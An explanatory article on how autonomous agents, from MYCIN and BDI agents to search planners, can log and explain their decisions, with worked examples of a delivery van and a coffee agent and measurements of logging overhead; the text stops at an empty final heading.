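# How autonomous agents can explain their decisions without impairing their planning

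## What does it mean for an agent to explain a decision, and how can that hinder planning?

An autonomous agent is a program, or a robot controlled by one, that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. Many agents plan by working out, before they act, a sequence of actions that should reach the goal. People who ride in such a machine, work beside it or are responsible for what it does will sometimes want to know the reasons for its choices. Researchers call the ability to supply those reasons explainable agency. Supplying them takes time and memory that the planner, the part of the agent that searches for the sequence of actions, also needs.

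### A van takes the longer way

*Why is My Route Different Today?* (Schild, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from Seattle in which heavy traffic on the Route 520 bridge leads a routing program to recommend I-90, a considerably longer route. Suppose a self-driving delivery van faces the same choice, with invented travel times. Route 520 takes 15 minutes on an empty road but 40 minutes today, and I-90 takes 25. The van takes I-90, and the customer on board asks why it went the longer way.

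The state is the situation at one moment, here the van's location and how long each road currently takes. An action changes the state, here by moving the van along one stretch of road, and the goal is any state in which the parcel is at its address. The planner searches by trying out sequences of actions on the map before the van drives any of them. The plan cost is the total of whatever the planner has to keep low, in this case minutes, so the planner prefers I-90, which takes 25 minutes, to Route 520, which takes 40. If a crash closes I-90 while the van is on its way, the planner replans by searching again from the van's current position. The route the van actually drives may then match none of the planner's plans, and the single question "why did you go that way?" is about two decisions based on different information.

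The right answer to the customer's question also depends on which alternative the customer has in mind. Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, adopt the psychologist Denis Hilton's point that every "why" question is contrastive: why A rather than B? The alternative B is called the foil. If the foil is Route 520, the answer is the traffic on the bridge. If the foil is driving around the end of the lake, the answer is distance, and if it is waiting an hour for the traffic to clear, the answer is presumably a delivery deadline. An explainer, meaning whatever component produces the explanation, can give a true answer that doesn't address the customer's question because it has assumed the wrong foil.

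Even with the foil settled, an agent can explain more than one thing. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explanations of the agent's decisions, of the algorithm that made them, and of the environment the agent acts in. For the van, these might be "I-90 had the lower total time", "the search stops after half a second and keeps the best route so far" and "there is a queue on the bridge". A customer probably wants to hear about the queue, while an engineer looking for a fault may need to know about the search's time limit.

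### BDI agents and language-model agents

Some agents store their reasons in a form that is already close to an explanation. A programmer equips a BDI agent with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) describes an air-traffic system of this kind on trial at Sydney airport. It uses "beliefs" for the agent's representation of the environment, "desires" for its objectives and their priorities, and "intentions" for the course of action it has currently chosen. These are ordinary data, and a belief may be just a variable or a database entry. The program runs in a cycle. It takes in new events, updates its beliefs, selects plans from a library, executes one step of an intention and starts again (de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, 2020, *BDI Agent Architectures*). Each rule in the library has a trigger, a condition on the agent's beliefs and a list of steps.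 The van's library might hold a rule that sends it over I-90 when a delivery lies across the lake and Route 520 is jammed, and the condition of that rule is most of the explanation. However, the agent only selects a plan that the programmer wrote in advance, whereas the van in the example searched for one.

Language-model agents are less rigidly structured. The programmer Simon Willison defines such an agent as one that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model, a neural network that produces text, writes a request for a tool such as a map service. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model processes next. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of these systems, the harness determines what information the model receives, what it can do and how the state of the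 task persists between steps. The harness can also record what passes through it. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines a transcript as the complete record of a test run, including tool calls, intermediate results and reasoning. "Reasoning" here means the reasoning trace, the text that a model writes before it answers or acts. But the model may compare routes inside the network, where there is no list of alternatives for the harness to copy. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, asks whether reliable explanations are always possible when an agent includes language models.

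### What an explainable agent has to do

*Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Langley, Meadows and colleagues, 2017) provides the standard definition of explainable agency as an autonomous agent's ability to explain its decisions and the reasoning that produced them. Its model example is a robot that plans and carries out a military mission, then summarizes it at a debriefing and answers a supervisor's questions. According to the paper, such a robot needs four abilities.

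- The agent can explain the decisions it made while generating a plan: which alternatives it considered, why it preferred one, and what it expected of each.
- It can report the actions it executed, in more or less detail as the occasion demands, and relate them to its inferences, goals and plans.
- It can explain how events departed from the plan and how it adapted. On request it can also propose what would have been better in hindsight, or describe what it would have done in other circumstances.
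- It can put all this in terms that people find familiar, such as beliefs, goals and activities, whatever form the information takes internally.

Answering the third of these requires running the decision again on an altered situation. A record of Tuesday's drive doesn't show what the van would have done if I-90 had been closed from the start, because that never happened.

Langley and colleagues propose three components to support the four abilities. The first is a way to represent the objects and activities of the agent's domain, as well as the choices that arise during search, the selections the agent makes and the criteria behind them. A planner that stores only the finished route cannot record that it considered Route 520. The second is an episodic memory, a store of particular past events, which holds the states, actions and values that the planner considered, the course of execution,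 the anomalies that forced a change of plan, and the reasons for each selection. The third is a retrieval process that interprets a question in at least a restricted form of English, finds the relevant part of the memory and reports it intelligibly. Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, adds that the agent must index the memory as it stores it. Without an index, the agent may have recorded the reason for a turn but be unable to find it.

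When Langley and colleagues wrote, they knew of no system with all four abilities. They argued that human judgement should be central to evaluating such a system, with people rating how clear and suitable its answers are and being tested on whether they can predict the agent better afterwards. In *Explainable Agency in Artificial Intelligence Research and Practice*, Tulli and Aha distinguish explainable agency from interpretable machine learning, which typically offers experts insight into a trained model. Like Langley and colleagues, they emphasise human evaluation, and they regard studies with human subjects as the best test of an agent's explanations. Such studies can show that an explanation helped someone, but it is harder to establish from them whether the explanation gave the agent's real reason.

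### Real reasons and convincing ones

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the distinction in its usual form. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it reflects the process that produced the decision. Suppose the van's planner evaluated I-90 first and ran out of time before evaluating Route 520. "There was heavy traffic on the Route 520 bridge" would then be true and plausible but not faithful, because the traffic had no effect on the choice. A customer who accepts this explanation will expect the van to use Route 520 on a quiet Sunday, when it may well take I-90 again.

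Asking people which explanation they prefer will not show whether an explanation is faithful to the process that produced the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should stay out of tests of faithfulness, since people who could tell whether an explanation matched the inner process would not have needed it. Better performance by users is not a reliable sign of faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with these highlights, which reveal when to trust the output, although the highlights misrepresent how the system reached it. Langley and colleagues emphasise human ratings, which is compatible with this argument only if the ratings are understood to measure something other than faithfulness.

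Language models make the problem acute because they are good at producing fluent, persuasive text. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers assess faithfulness through proxies, which rest on differing assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. An explanation is shorter than the process it describes and so leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg would therefore ask whether it is faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs, instead of demanding a yes-or-no verdict.

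Langley's 2019 paper sets a stricter standard, under which an explanation must give genuine insight into why the agent acted, not just a plausible story composed afterwards. Langley concludes that agents should make their decisions in transparent ways, which rules out opaque policies learned from large training sets. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that one can recognise a transparent method without testing it. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that any claim that a method is "inherently interpretable" needs checking. They cite attention mechanisms, the parts of a neural network that weight some inputs more heavily than others. Researchers had taken these to be interpretable until later work cast doubt on their faithfulness.

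Explaining a decision also differs from justifying it, which means showing that it was right by some standard. In Langley's example, a driver runs red lights while rushing a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital, and afterwards says that saving a life came before obeying traffic laws. This statement both explains and justifies the driving, because the driver did act on that priority. But if the delivery company has a rule against using the streets that lead to Route 520, the rule justifies the van's choice of I-90 without explaining it when the planner compared only travel times. Conversely, "The search ran out of time" may be a faithful explanation of a choice but a poor justification for it.

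### Where the explanation comes from

An agent's designer can arrange for explanations in three main ways. The first is to have the planner log what it perceives, considers and chooses as it searches and acts. The explainer later reads this log, also called a trace. The second is to have a separate module question the planner by making it produce a hypothetical plan that includes what the questioner suggested. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) argues that most explicit questions of the form "why A rather than B?" need a plan of this kind. In *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019), the answer lists the actions that the suggestion added or removed and the difference in plan cost. The third way is to have a separate module describe the planner's behaviour from outside, without questioning it.

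The remaining arrangement is limited introspection, in which the agent reports on its internal states by drawing on those states directly, rather than inferring them from its behaviour. A symbolic program might inspect its current goals, or rerun its decision procedure on a recorded situation, which is called replay. A language model might answer a question about why it chose one tool over another. The introspection is limited in both cases because no agent reports everything that goes on inside it.

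All three arrangements turn information about a choice into an answer a person can use. They differ in where that information comes from and in when obtaining it requires effort from the agent. A log takes effort before anyone asks for an explanation, while a module or an introspective report takes most of its effort afterward.

### Four ways to hinder the planner

The most obvious problem is slower computation. Unless a program has a spare processor, it can't search while it is writing a record, so a planner with a fixed deadline may compare fewer routes and choose a worse one. Composing the explanation can also be harder than making the plan. Schild and colleagues first define an explanation as a set of congested road stretches for which the route would still be the quickest with today's traffic on those stretches and empty roads everywhere else. For the van, the Route 520 bridge alone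 is enough. Finding the quickest route is routine, but finding the smallest such set is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that stays fast on every large map. Schild and colleagues therefore solve an easier version, in which a stretch may carry part of its actual delay.

Explanations also take up memory and storage. A trip with 20 junctions and two ways out of each allows 2<sup>20</sup> sequences of turns, which is more than a million. The van drives only one of them. A competent planner examines only a fraction of the sequences, but the kind of episodic memory that Langley and colleagues describe grows with everything the planner considers, and the finished plan may be a very small part of that. The extra time and storage together are the overhead of explanation.

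Delay can also do harm by changing what the agent does. Rao and Georgeff observe that the world may change while an agent is still choosing what to do, and that a faster method of choosing, even a less optimal one, reduces this risk. Logging increases the risk by slowing the choice. If it delays a decision by two seconds, the van may have passed the junction, or a new traffic report may have arrived, and the agent then does something it would not have done with the log switched off. A BDI agent faces the same difficulty each time it reconsiders its intentions. Reconsidering at every step takes a lot of computation and never reconsidering is risky, so if logging slows each reconsideration, the designer may have to allow fewer of them.

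Finally, an agent may choose a plan because it is easy to explain. Baier and colleagues mention work in robotics on "explicable" behaviour, which is meant to avoid confusing the people who watch the robots. Suppose a route through back streets would take the van 23 minutes and fourteen turns. A planner that considers only travel time would choose it, but one that also penalises plans that are hard to explain would take I-90. The customer would then get a one-line reason but arrive two minutes later. Designers may knowingly accept that delay. Langley's demand for transparent methods can also lead to slower routes, if it rules out an opaque planner that would have found better ones.

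## What must a planner record to answer "why" afterwards?

Programs were explaining themselves from logs decades before the term "explainable agency" existed. MYCIN, a program from the 1970s, advised doctors on treating serious infections. It was an expert system, meaning it stored specialists' knowledge as if-then rules and chained these together to reach a conclusion. MYCIN only asked questions and gave advice, so it was hardly an autonomous agent, but its explanations had problems that designers of agents still face.

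### What MYCIN's explanations left out

MYCIN's explanations grew out of a debugging tool. Edward Shortliffe, who developed the program, had added a command that displayed the LISP code for the rule behind MYCIN's current question. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the research group realised that an English version would partly justify the question to a doctor.

The command became WHY. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives an example in which MYCIN asks a doctor whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and MYCIN displays the rule it is trying to apply. It has already established the organism's shape, gram stain (a laboratory test) and response to oxygen. If the patient caught the infection elsewhere, that would be strong evidence, 0.8 on MYCIN's scale of certainty, for one family of bacteria. Typing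 WHY again displays the goal one level higher, identifying the organism. The command HOW works in the other direction. When the doctor asks how MYCIN established the gram stain, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question.

MYCIN drew these answers from a "history tree" that it built during the consultation. Each node held a goal and how the program had pursued it, either by asking the user or by trying rules. For each rule, MYCIN stored whether it had succeeded and, if not, why it had failed. It used these failures to answer "why not" questions, by naming what had blocked the rules that would have led to the other conclusion.

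Such answers are faithful, since the rule on the screen is the one the program was applying, but they could still fail their readers, for example by giving too much detail about the program's internal workings. Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* describes a program that adjusted doses of the heart drug digitalis. Asked how it had allowed for a patient's thyroid condition, the program listed everything it had done, including three steps that only updated lists for its own later use. The important step was setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.67, but the program never stated plainly that it was going to lower the dose. Swartout argues that the bookkeeping steps are more likely to confuse a doctor than to help.

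Swartout's main complaint is that a trace doesn't give the reasons for the code itself. A program can give good advice without containing the knowledge its programmer used, just as a cook can bake a good cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder. In informal trials in 1979, a user of the digitalis program asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout himself had to answer that the patient was due for surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug.

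Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* describes the same gap in MYCIN, which had a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The rule exists because the drug settles in developing bones and can blacken permanent teeth. MYCIN could follow the rule and display it on request, but it contained neither of these facts.

The order of MYCIN's questions was also hard to explain. If a doctor wondered why MYCIN asked about alcoholism before steroids, the true answer, according to Clancey, might be that it tried rule 535 before rule 543, and the numbers reflected only the order in which people had entered the rules. In other cases the order was deliberate. Someone writing a rule might list meningitis before bacterial infection as part of a diagnostic strategy, but MYCIN had no record of that strategy. A doctor reading the trace could not tell whether an order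 was deliberate.

Paris, in *Explainable Expert Systems*, attributes these gaps to the lack of a design record. Expert system builders mentally combine general facts and problem-solving methods into specific rules, and write down only the rules. Swartout addressed this with XPLAIN, in which a second program wrote the digitalis adviser from general principles and saved each step of the derivation. One principle was to reduce a drug's dose if some factor makes its harmful effects worse. When the adviser lowered a dose, XPLAIN could trace that step back to the principle. XPLAIN created this record before the adviser ran, so recording didn't slow consultations.

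A design record cannot replace a log, however. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey describes the justifications for a rule as after-the-fact rationales that help people interpret the rule and improve it later. Researchers had once regarded these justifications as objective documentation of why the rule was correct. A design record might show why the delivery van's planner minimises travel time, but only a log from the day of the trip can show that the planner chose I-90 over the jammed Route 520 because of travel time.

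### What a log can hold

A fuller log lets an explainer answer more kinds of questions. The entries in this table are for the van.

| Recorded item | Example entry | Question it makes answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 9:02, traffic report: Route 520 bridge jammed | What information did the van have when it set off? |
| State changes | 9:14, van at junction 6, I-90 now closed | What had changed by the time it turned round? |
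| Chosen plan | Load parcel, cross by I-90, hand parcel over | What did the van intend to do next? |
| Causal links | Crossing by I-90 brings the van to the address, where it must be to hand the parcel over | Why was this step necessary? |
| Rejected alternatives | Route 520 | Did the van consider Route 520? |
| Selection criteria | Fewest minutes: I-90 takes 25, Route 520 takes 40 | Why I-90 rather than Route 520? |

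A causal link connects an action that produces a condition to a later action that needs it. MYCIN's history tree recorded rejected alternatives as failed rules, but it recorded no reason for trying one rule before another.

An agent can record only the changes to its beliefs and goals, which slows it much less than saving its whole state at every step. In *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, Koeman, Dennis and colleagues build on earlier work by Koeman showing that these changes are enough to reconstruct a run.

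Early agents rarely recorded the criteria they used to choose between activities. Langley cites two agents for military missions, by Johnson (1994) and by van Lent and colleagues (2004). Both recorded their decisions, gave reasons on request and answered questions about altered circumstances. But they followed knowledge people had given them instead of generating their own plans, and they didn't state why one activity was preferable to another.

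The criterion may be a goal, which a plan either reaches or misses, or a numerical function that weighs several features. Langley points out that such functions show how a plan handles trade-offs. If the van's planner weighs travel time against tolls, the log must include the time and toll for both routes, because travel times alone cannot explain a choice that depended on a toll.

### How a BDI agent answers from its log

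Koeman and colleagues based their explanations of BDI agents on two debugging systems, Hindriks's for the agent language GOAL and Winikoff's for AgentSpeak. Both systems store events in order and explain each event by earlier ones. For instance, an agent performed an action because the action's preconditions held and the agent had previously selected a plan containing it. Koeman and colleagues applied this method to another BDI language, Gwendolen, and designed the answers for ordinary users.

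In each cycle, a Gwendolen agent picks an intention to work on, lists the applicable plans (those whose trigger and condition fit the current situation), selects one, carries out one step and checks its sensors. It logs these events as they happen, along with the ID number of the intention involved. To answer "why did you do X?", the explainer starts at the entry for X and works backwards:

1. It finds the most recent entry, for the same intention, in which the agent selected a plan containing X.
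2. It finds the condition that made this plan applicable and reports the beliefs that satisfied it.
3. It finds the event that the plan was a response to, such as a new goal or a new belief.
4. If the user wants to know more, it explains that goal or belief in the same way. A belief might come from a sensor, from the programmer or from an earlier plan.

The ID numbers are necessary because an agent may switch between intentions. If the van selected a plan for reporting its position just before it turned left, an explainer without ID numbers might cite that plan as the reason for the turn. Winikoff avoided this problem in his AgentSpeak system by assuming that an agent finishes one plan before it does anything else.

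Koeman and colleagues showed sample answers to the developers of an agent that guides drones around oil rigs. The developers thought their users would find the answers useful, but this was informal feedback on a prototype, not a test with users.

The four steps above yield a goal and some beliefs, but no preference among plans. By default, a Gwendolen agent selects the first applicable plan in its program. Koeman and colleagues also print a log from a small robot with a stop switch, programmed in a different BDI language. The log lists two applicable plans and the one the robot selected, with no reason for the selection. As with MYCIN's rules, the reason for a choice may just be the order in which someone typed the options.

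### An example with a goal-plan tree

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, includes preferences, which the paper calls "valuings". The method uses a goal-plan tree, a diagram of an agent's goals, the alternative ways of reaching them and the steps in each. In Winikoff's example, an agent can get coffee in three ways:

- Get coffee (choose one option)
  - Kitchen coffee, if a staff card is available (do in order)
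    - Get a staff card (choose one option)
      - Get own card, if the agent has one
      - Get a colleague's card, if one is available
    - Go to the kitchen
    - Get the coffee
  - Office coffee, if Ann is in her office (do in order)
    - Go to the office, take a coffee pod, get the coffee
  - Shop coffee, if the agent has money (do in order)
    - Go to the shop, pay, get the coffee

Suppose the agent has money and its own card, a colleague's card is also available, and Ann is out. The agent gets its own card and then coffee from the kitchen. The user asks, "Why did you get your own card?" The log below is invented, but its right-hand column lists the six reasons that Winikoff's method produces.

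| Step | Log entry | Reason it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sensed that Ann is not in her office | Office coffee was impossible |
| 2 | Added the goal "get coffee" | |
| 3 | Found two applicable plans: kitchen coffee (staff card available) and shop coffee (has money) | A staff card was available |
| 4 | Selected kitchen coffee, ranked above shop coffee | The agent wanted kitchen coffee; it preferred this to shop coffee |
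| 5 | Added the goal "get a staff card" | |
| 6 | Found two applicable plans: own card (has one) and colleague's card (available) | The agent had its own card |
| 7 | Selected own card, ranked above colleague's card | It preferred its own card to a colleague's |
| 8 | Got own card | |

The explainer starts at step 8 and finds the selection of that option at step 7, the belief that made it possible at step 6, and the larger plan it belonged to at step 4. It leaves out the goal "get coffee" because "get kitchen coffee" is more informative. Step 1 must be in the log because a Gwendolen agent records only the conditions that held. The list of applicable plans shows that office coffee was unavailable, but the explainer needs the belief about Ann to explain why. The answer might read: "I wanted coffee from the kitchen. A staff card was available, and I had my own, which I preferred to a colleague's.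 Ann wasn't in her office, and I prefer kitchen coffee to shop coffee."

In this log the agent records its rankings at steps 4 and 7, but Winikoff's basic method doesn't require them. That method infers a preference whenever the agent passes over an available option. If the agent merely took the first plan in its program, "I preferred my own card" would be plausible but not faithful. Winikoff notes that a designer can add values to the tree to explain a preference more precisely, for example that the kitchen coffee is free while the shop's is better but expensive. That explanation is faithful only if the agent used those values to choose.

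### Shorter answers to contrastive questions

Six reasons are a lot to give for getting one staff card. Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021) note in *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* that not every goal or belief an explainer could take from a log is useful in an explanation. Winikoff uses the foil to select among them. If the user asks why the agent got its own card instead of a colleague's, the reasons for choosing the kitchen are irrelevant, because both cards would have led there. The method therefore removes the goals and conditions that lie above both options in the tree. The two remaining reasons are that the agent had its own card and preferred it. If the user names no foil, the method combines the answers for every possible foil.

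To measure how much shorter contrastive explanations are than full ones, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes each and compared the two for every action and every valid foil. Once full explanations exceeded about ten reasons, the median length of the contrastive explanations stayed roughly constant as the full ones grew. Contrastive explanations were also much shorter for two existing trees, one for a lift controller and one for a logistics program.

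Winikoff then tested the explanations on people recruited online. He kept 104 of the 161 responses, removing 30 from people who failed attention checks and 27 from people whose answers about trust were inconsistent. Participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. One group saw full explanations, another contrastive ones, and a third none. At the end, all three groups compared full and contrastive explanations side by side.

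Participants preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, and showed no significant preference in the remaining two. Ratings of quality and level of detail did not differ significantly. However, participants who had seen contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than those who had seen full ones, by roughly half a point on a five-point scale (p = 0.009 for the robot and 0.042 for the drone). They were also more confident that the robot had acted correctly in two of its three scenarios. They felt they understood the system better in only one of the six scenarios (p = 0.04), which is weak evidence given the number of tests.

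Neither type of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who had read full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who had read none. Winikoff suggests that long or complex explanations may reduce trust and confidence, although only the fall in confidence was statistically significant.

A contrastive explanation can fail to answer a user's question if it uses the wrong foil, as one of the pancake scenarios shows. The robot flips a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation is "I did this because I have a spatula." The foil was flipping the pancake by tossing it. A participant who wondered why the robot was flipping the pancake at that moment needed to know that the first side was ready, which only the full explanation included. Participants preferred the full explanation in this scenario,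 and Winikoff recommends letting users state the foil themselves.

The study doesn't show whether one type of explanation is more faithful than the other. Software generated both types from the same trees, and the participants read about invented situations in which the systems behaved sensibly. Greater trust was appropriate in those situations, but contrastive explanations would do harm if they also increased trust in a faulty agent.

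### Why a search-based planner is harder to explain

Unlike the coffee agent, a planner that searches has no ready-made list of options, and it normally keeps only the winning plan. The causal links in that plan can explain a good deal. The van's plan is to load the parcel, cross the lake by I-90 and hand the parcel over. The handover requires the parcel to be on board, which loading achieves, and the van to be at the address, which crossing achieves. An explainer can therefore say why each step is there and work out what would go wrong without it. Winikoff's method uses the same kind of link to shorten answers. Its explanation of buying coffee at the shop leaves out that the agent was at the shop, because an earlier step had brought it there.

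But the causal links don't explain why the van took I-90 instead of Route 520. Both crossings bring the van to the address, so the plan would have had exactly the same links either way. "I took I-90 because I had to reach the customer" explains why the van left the depot, but it doesn't answer a customer who asks why the van went the longer way.

The missing reason is in the branches the planner pruned, which are the partial plans it abandoned during the search. Suppose the 40 minutes on Route 520 include 5 minutes to the bridge, 30 minutes on it and 5 minutes after it. The planner has already found the I-90 route, which takes 25 minutes. When it tries Route 520, the total reaches 35 minutes at the far end of the bridge, so it abandons that branch without adding the last stretch. It might log "Route 520: abandoned after bridge, 35 minutes so far, best route 25". The answer to the customer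 is then that Route 520 was already slower by the end of the bridge. It is also true that Route 520 would have taken 40 minutes, but the planner never calculated that total.

The entry should include the reason the planner abandoned a branch, because a list of rejected routes doesn't show which of several reasons applied. The branch may be impossible because a street is too narrow for the van, or pointless because another route reaches the same junction sooner. The time limit may also expire before the planner has finished with the branch, leaving it unknown whether that route was better.

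Many planners also prune a branch if the time so far plus an estimate of the time remaining exceeds the best total. If the estimate was 12 minutes and the real figure was 4, the planner may have discarded the best route, and an engineer could discover this from the log. The log would not show why the designer chose that way of estimating, just as MYCIN's trace did not show what tetracycline does to children's teeth.

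Even a complete record of pruned branches covers only what the planner tried. If the customer asks about a ferry that was never on the planner's map, the record has no entry for it, and a separate module would have to make the planner produce a hypothetical plan that includes the ferry.

Recording pruned branches takes less space than recording every possible plan, because one entry can cover many plans. On the trip with 20 two-way junctions, a branch that the planner abandons after the third junction rules out 2<sup>17</sup>, or 131,072, complete routes. But a planner that abandons thousands of branches would still write thousands of entries, and the customer will probably ask about only one or two.

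## How much does logging slow an agent or change its behaviour?

One of the most detailed measurements comes from *Omniscient Debugging for Cognitive Agent Programs* (Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker, 2017), in which four agents written in the agent language GOAL control characters in Unreal Tournament, a fast shooting game. In omniscient debugging, a programmer steps backwards through a finished run to find the cause of a mistake. The log must therefore contain enough to reconstruct the agent's beliefs and goals at any moment, which would also help an explainer.

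### Four designs for a log

Koeman and colleagues compared four logging designs. The smallest log holds only the events that reach the agent from outside, such as sensor readings and messages. The debugger recovers the agent's state at a given moment by restarting the agent and feeding it these events at the right times. Recovery took about 2.5 seconds for a one-minute run. This method fails if the agent makes random choices, because the rerun may take a different course.

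A change log also holds every belief or goal that the agent gained or lost. The debugger can apply or undo these changes without running the agent, so random choices don't affect the replay, and going from one end of the run to the other took half a second. The log has to hold changes instead of the program's instructions, because undoing an instruction to add a belief the agent already had would wrongly delete that belief.

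The third design also records source locations, the places in the program that the agent passed through, so that a programmer can see which rule led to a change. The last design repeatedly stores the agent's complete state. The table gives totals for all four agents, averaged over ten one-minute runs.

| Log | What one can reconstruct | Decision cycles | Compared with no log | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
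| None | Nothing | 3,256 | | |
| Outside events | Any state, by rerunning a deterministic agent | 3,266 | no real change | 8 MB |
| Events and state changes | Any state, without rerunning | 2,974 | 9% fewer | 16 MB |
| The same, with source locations | Any state, and the code that led to it | 2,937 | 10% fewer | 21 MB |
| Full snapshots | Any state, read directly | 316 | 90% fewer | 1,560 MB |

The game unfolds differently each time, so differences of a percent or so mean little, but snapshots slowed every agent far more than that. Without a log, the slowest agent completed 496 cycles a minute and the fastest 1,453, but with snapshots all four completed about 80. Saving roughly 5 MB of state per cycle evidently took so much longer than deciding what to do that all the agents ran at about the same speed. The change log with source locations needed about 7 KB per cycle.

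Omniscient debuggers for the general-purpose languages Java and Smalltalk slow programs by a factor of 2 to 300. One of the Java debuggers records every change to every variable, and a single decision can involve many such changes. The GOAL log records only their results, such as a new belief. Koeman and colleagues warn that the comparison is rough, because each debugger's developers tested it on different programs.

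### Does a slower agent behave differently?

Even a 10% slowdown from logging can change what an agent does. For example, a self-driving van might pass a junction before it has decided whether to turn. The log would then accurately record what the van did, but the van might have acted differently without logging.

Koeman and colleagues therefore checked whether agents failed the same tests with and without the change log and source locations. They used programs that first-year computer science students had written, along with tests, to control simulated robots handling blocks. There were 84 programs with one agent and 42 with three. The experiment had three steps:

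1. Run each program's tests 100 times without a log and note every failure.
2. Repeat the tests until all those failures have occurred again, and count the runs this takes. Do this in ten sessions, with at most 1,000 runs in each.
3. Do the same with the log switched on.

The final experiment took almost 23,000 runs and about 330 hours. All the failures occurred again with the log on, and no new ones appeared. The single-agent programs reproduced their failures on every run. The three-agent programs needed 11 runs on average to reproduce theirs, and up to 300 in a few cases. The number of runs needed did not differ significantly with and without the log (Wilcoxon signed-rank test for paired measurements, p = 0.43).

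This p-value means that if the log had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 43% of the time. The result is consistent with no effect, but it may also be consistent with a small one. To show that any effect is negligible, an experimenter would have to set the largest tolerable difference beforehand, say two extra runs, and then show that the plausible range for the true difference lies within that limit.

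The experiment also left out some of the failures that a delay would be most likely to cause. Koeman and colleagues stopped each test after 60 seconds and ignored failures due to time-outs because these don't recur consistently, but a slower agent is more likely to run out of time. They also excluded a few extreme cases that needed more than 500 runs, and failures that rare may well depend on exact timing. They describe the block-handling environment as "rather static", so a delay probably matters less there than in the shooting game. They measured the agents' speed in the shooting game but did not repeat the failure test there. A robot can also fetch blocks in a different order and still pass. The results are therefore good evidence that the log can be used to find bugs in programs like these, but weaker evidence that a logged agent makes the same choices as an unlogged one.

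The Gwendolen explainer uses the same storage method with a longer log. Koeman and colleagues did not report its overhead, which could exceed 10%.

### How to make logging cheap

Most of the savings in GOAL come from recording differences and ignoring low-level events. Koeman and colleagues also suggest queuing each entry in memory and having a separate, low-priority thread copy it to a file. The agent then waits only for the write to memory, which is much faster than a write to disk.

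Robot software uses similar methods. Many robots run on ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2), a framework in which components such as a camera driver and a planner exchange messages. *ros2_tracing* (Bédard, Lütkebohle and Dagenais, 2022) adds tracepoints to ROS 2, places in the code that record an event whenever tracing is on. A component's name and other fixed details go into the log once, at start-up. Later entries carry only an identifier, which keeps them short.

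To measure the overhead of tracing, Bédard and colleagues sent messages from one component to another for an hour at a time, at four message sizes and four rates, with all tracepoints either on or off. Tracing delayed a message by 0.0033 milliseconds on average. This was between 1% and 15% of its travel time, with the highest percentages for the smallest messages. In a simulated driving system that they also traced, ordinary competition for the processor made one thread wait 9.9 milliseconds, about 3,000 times the average tracing delay. If tracing adds too much delay, an engineer can switch on only about half the tracepoints and still get basic information, or trace only some components.

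These figures cover messages and the functions that handle them. The tracepoints don't record which routes a planner rejected, and a planner may reject routes much faster than a robot sends messages.

### A planner that expands a million nodes a second

A planner expands a node by taking a situation it has already reached and working out which situations can follow. As a back-of-envelope calculation, a planner that expands a million nodes a second spends 1,000 nanoseconds on each. Suppose it logs five 8-byte numbers per node: the node, its parent, the cost so far, the estimated remaining cost, and a code for whether and why the planner pruned it. Suppose also that writing an entry takes as long as one tracepoint, which Bédard and colleagues put at about 158 nanoseconds on a desktop processor.

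- **Time:** Each node now takes 1,158 nanoseconds, so the planner expands about 864,000 nodes a second, 14% fewer than before.
- **Storage:** The log grows by about 35 MB a second, or 124 GB an hour.
- **With one entry per 1,000 nodes:** The slowdown is about 0.02%, and the log grows by 40 KB a second.

The lost time may do little harm. If each additional step in a plan doubles the number of nodes, a planner that expands 14% fewer nodes loses only about a fifth of a step of lookahead. Storage is a bigger problem, and a queue only delays it. In *ros2probe*, Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026) recorded messages on a Raspberry Pi, a small computer, mounted on a mobile robot. At about 33 MB a second, the computer's memory card could not keep up, and the waiting messages accumulated in memory.

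Some planners log every node. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) describes how to make A*, a standard search algorithm, write out a proof that no plan has a lower cost. According to the paper, this multiplies the running time by a constant factor, provided that justifying the planner's cost estimates also adds only a constant factor. The slowdown factor therefore doesn't grow with the size of the problem, but it could be 1.1 or 10, and the difference would matter for a planner with a half-second deadline.

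Recording only some of the nodes avoids nearly all of the overhead, but it can mislead a reader. *GONDOR to the Rescue* (2026), which tests a low-memory planner, logs the progress of failed searches only every 1,000 expansions, so its graphs show artificial clusters at 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 nodes. The greater danger for explanation is that the planner may not have logged the branch a customer asks about, because logging at this rate skips 999 of every 1,000 nodes.

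### Recorders that get in the robot's way

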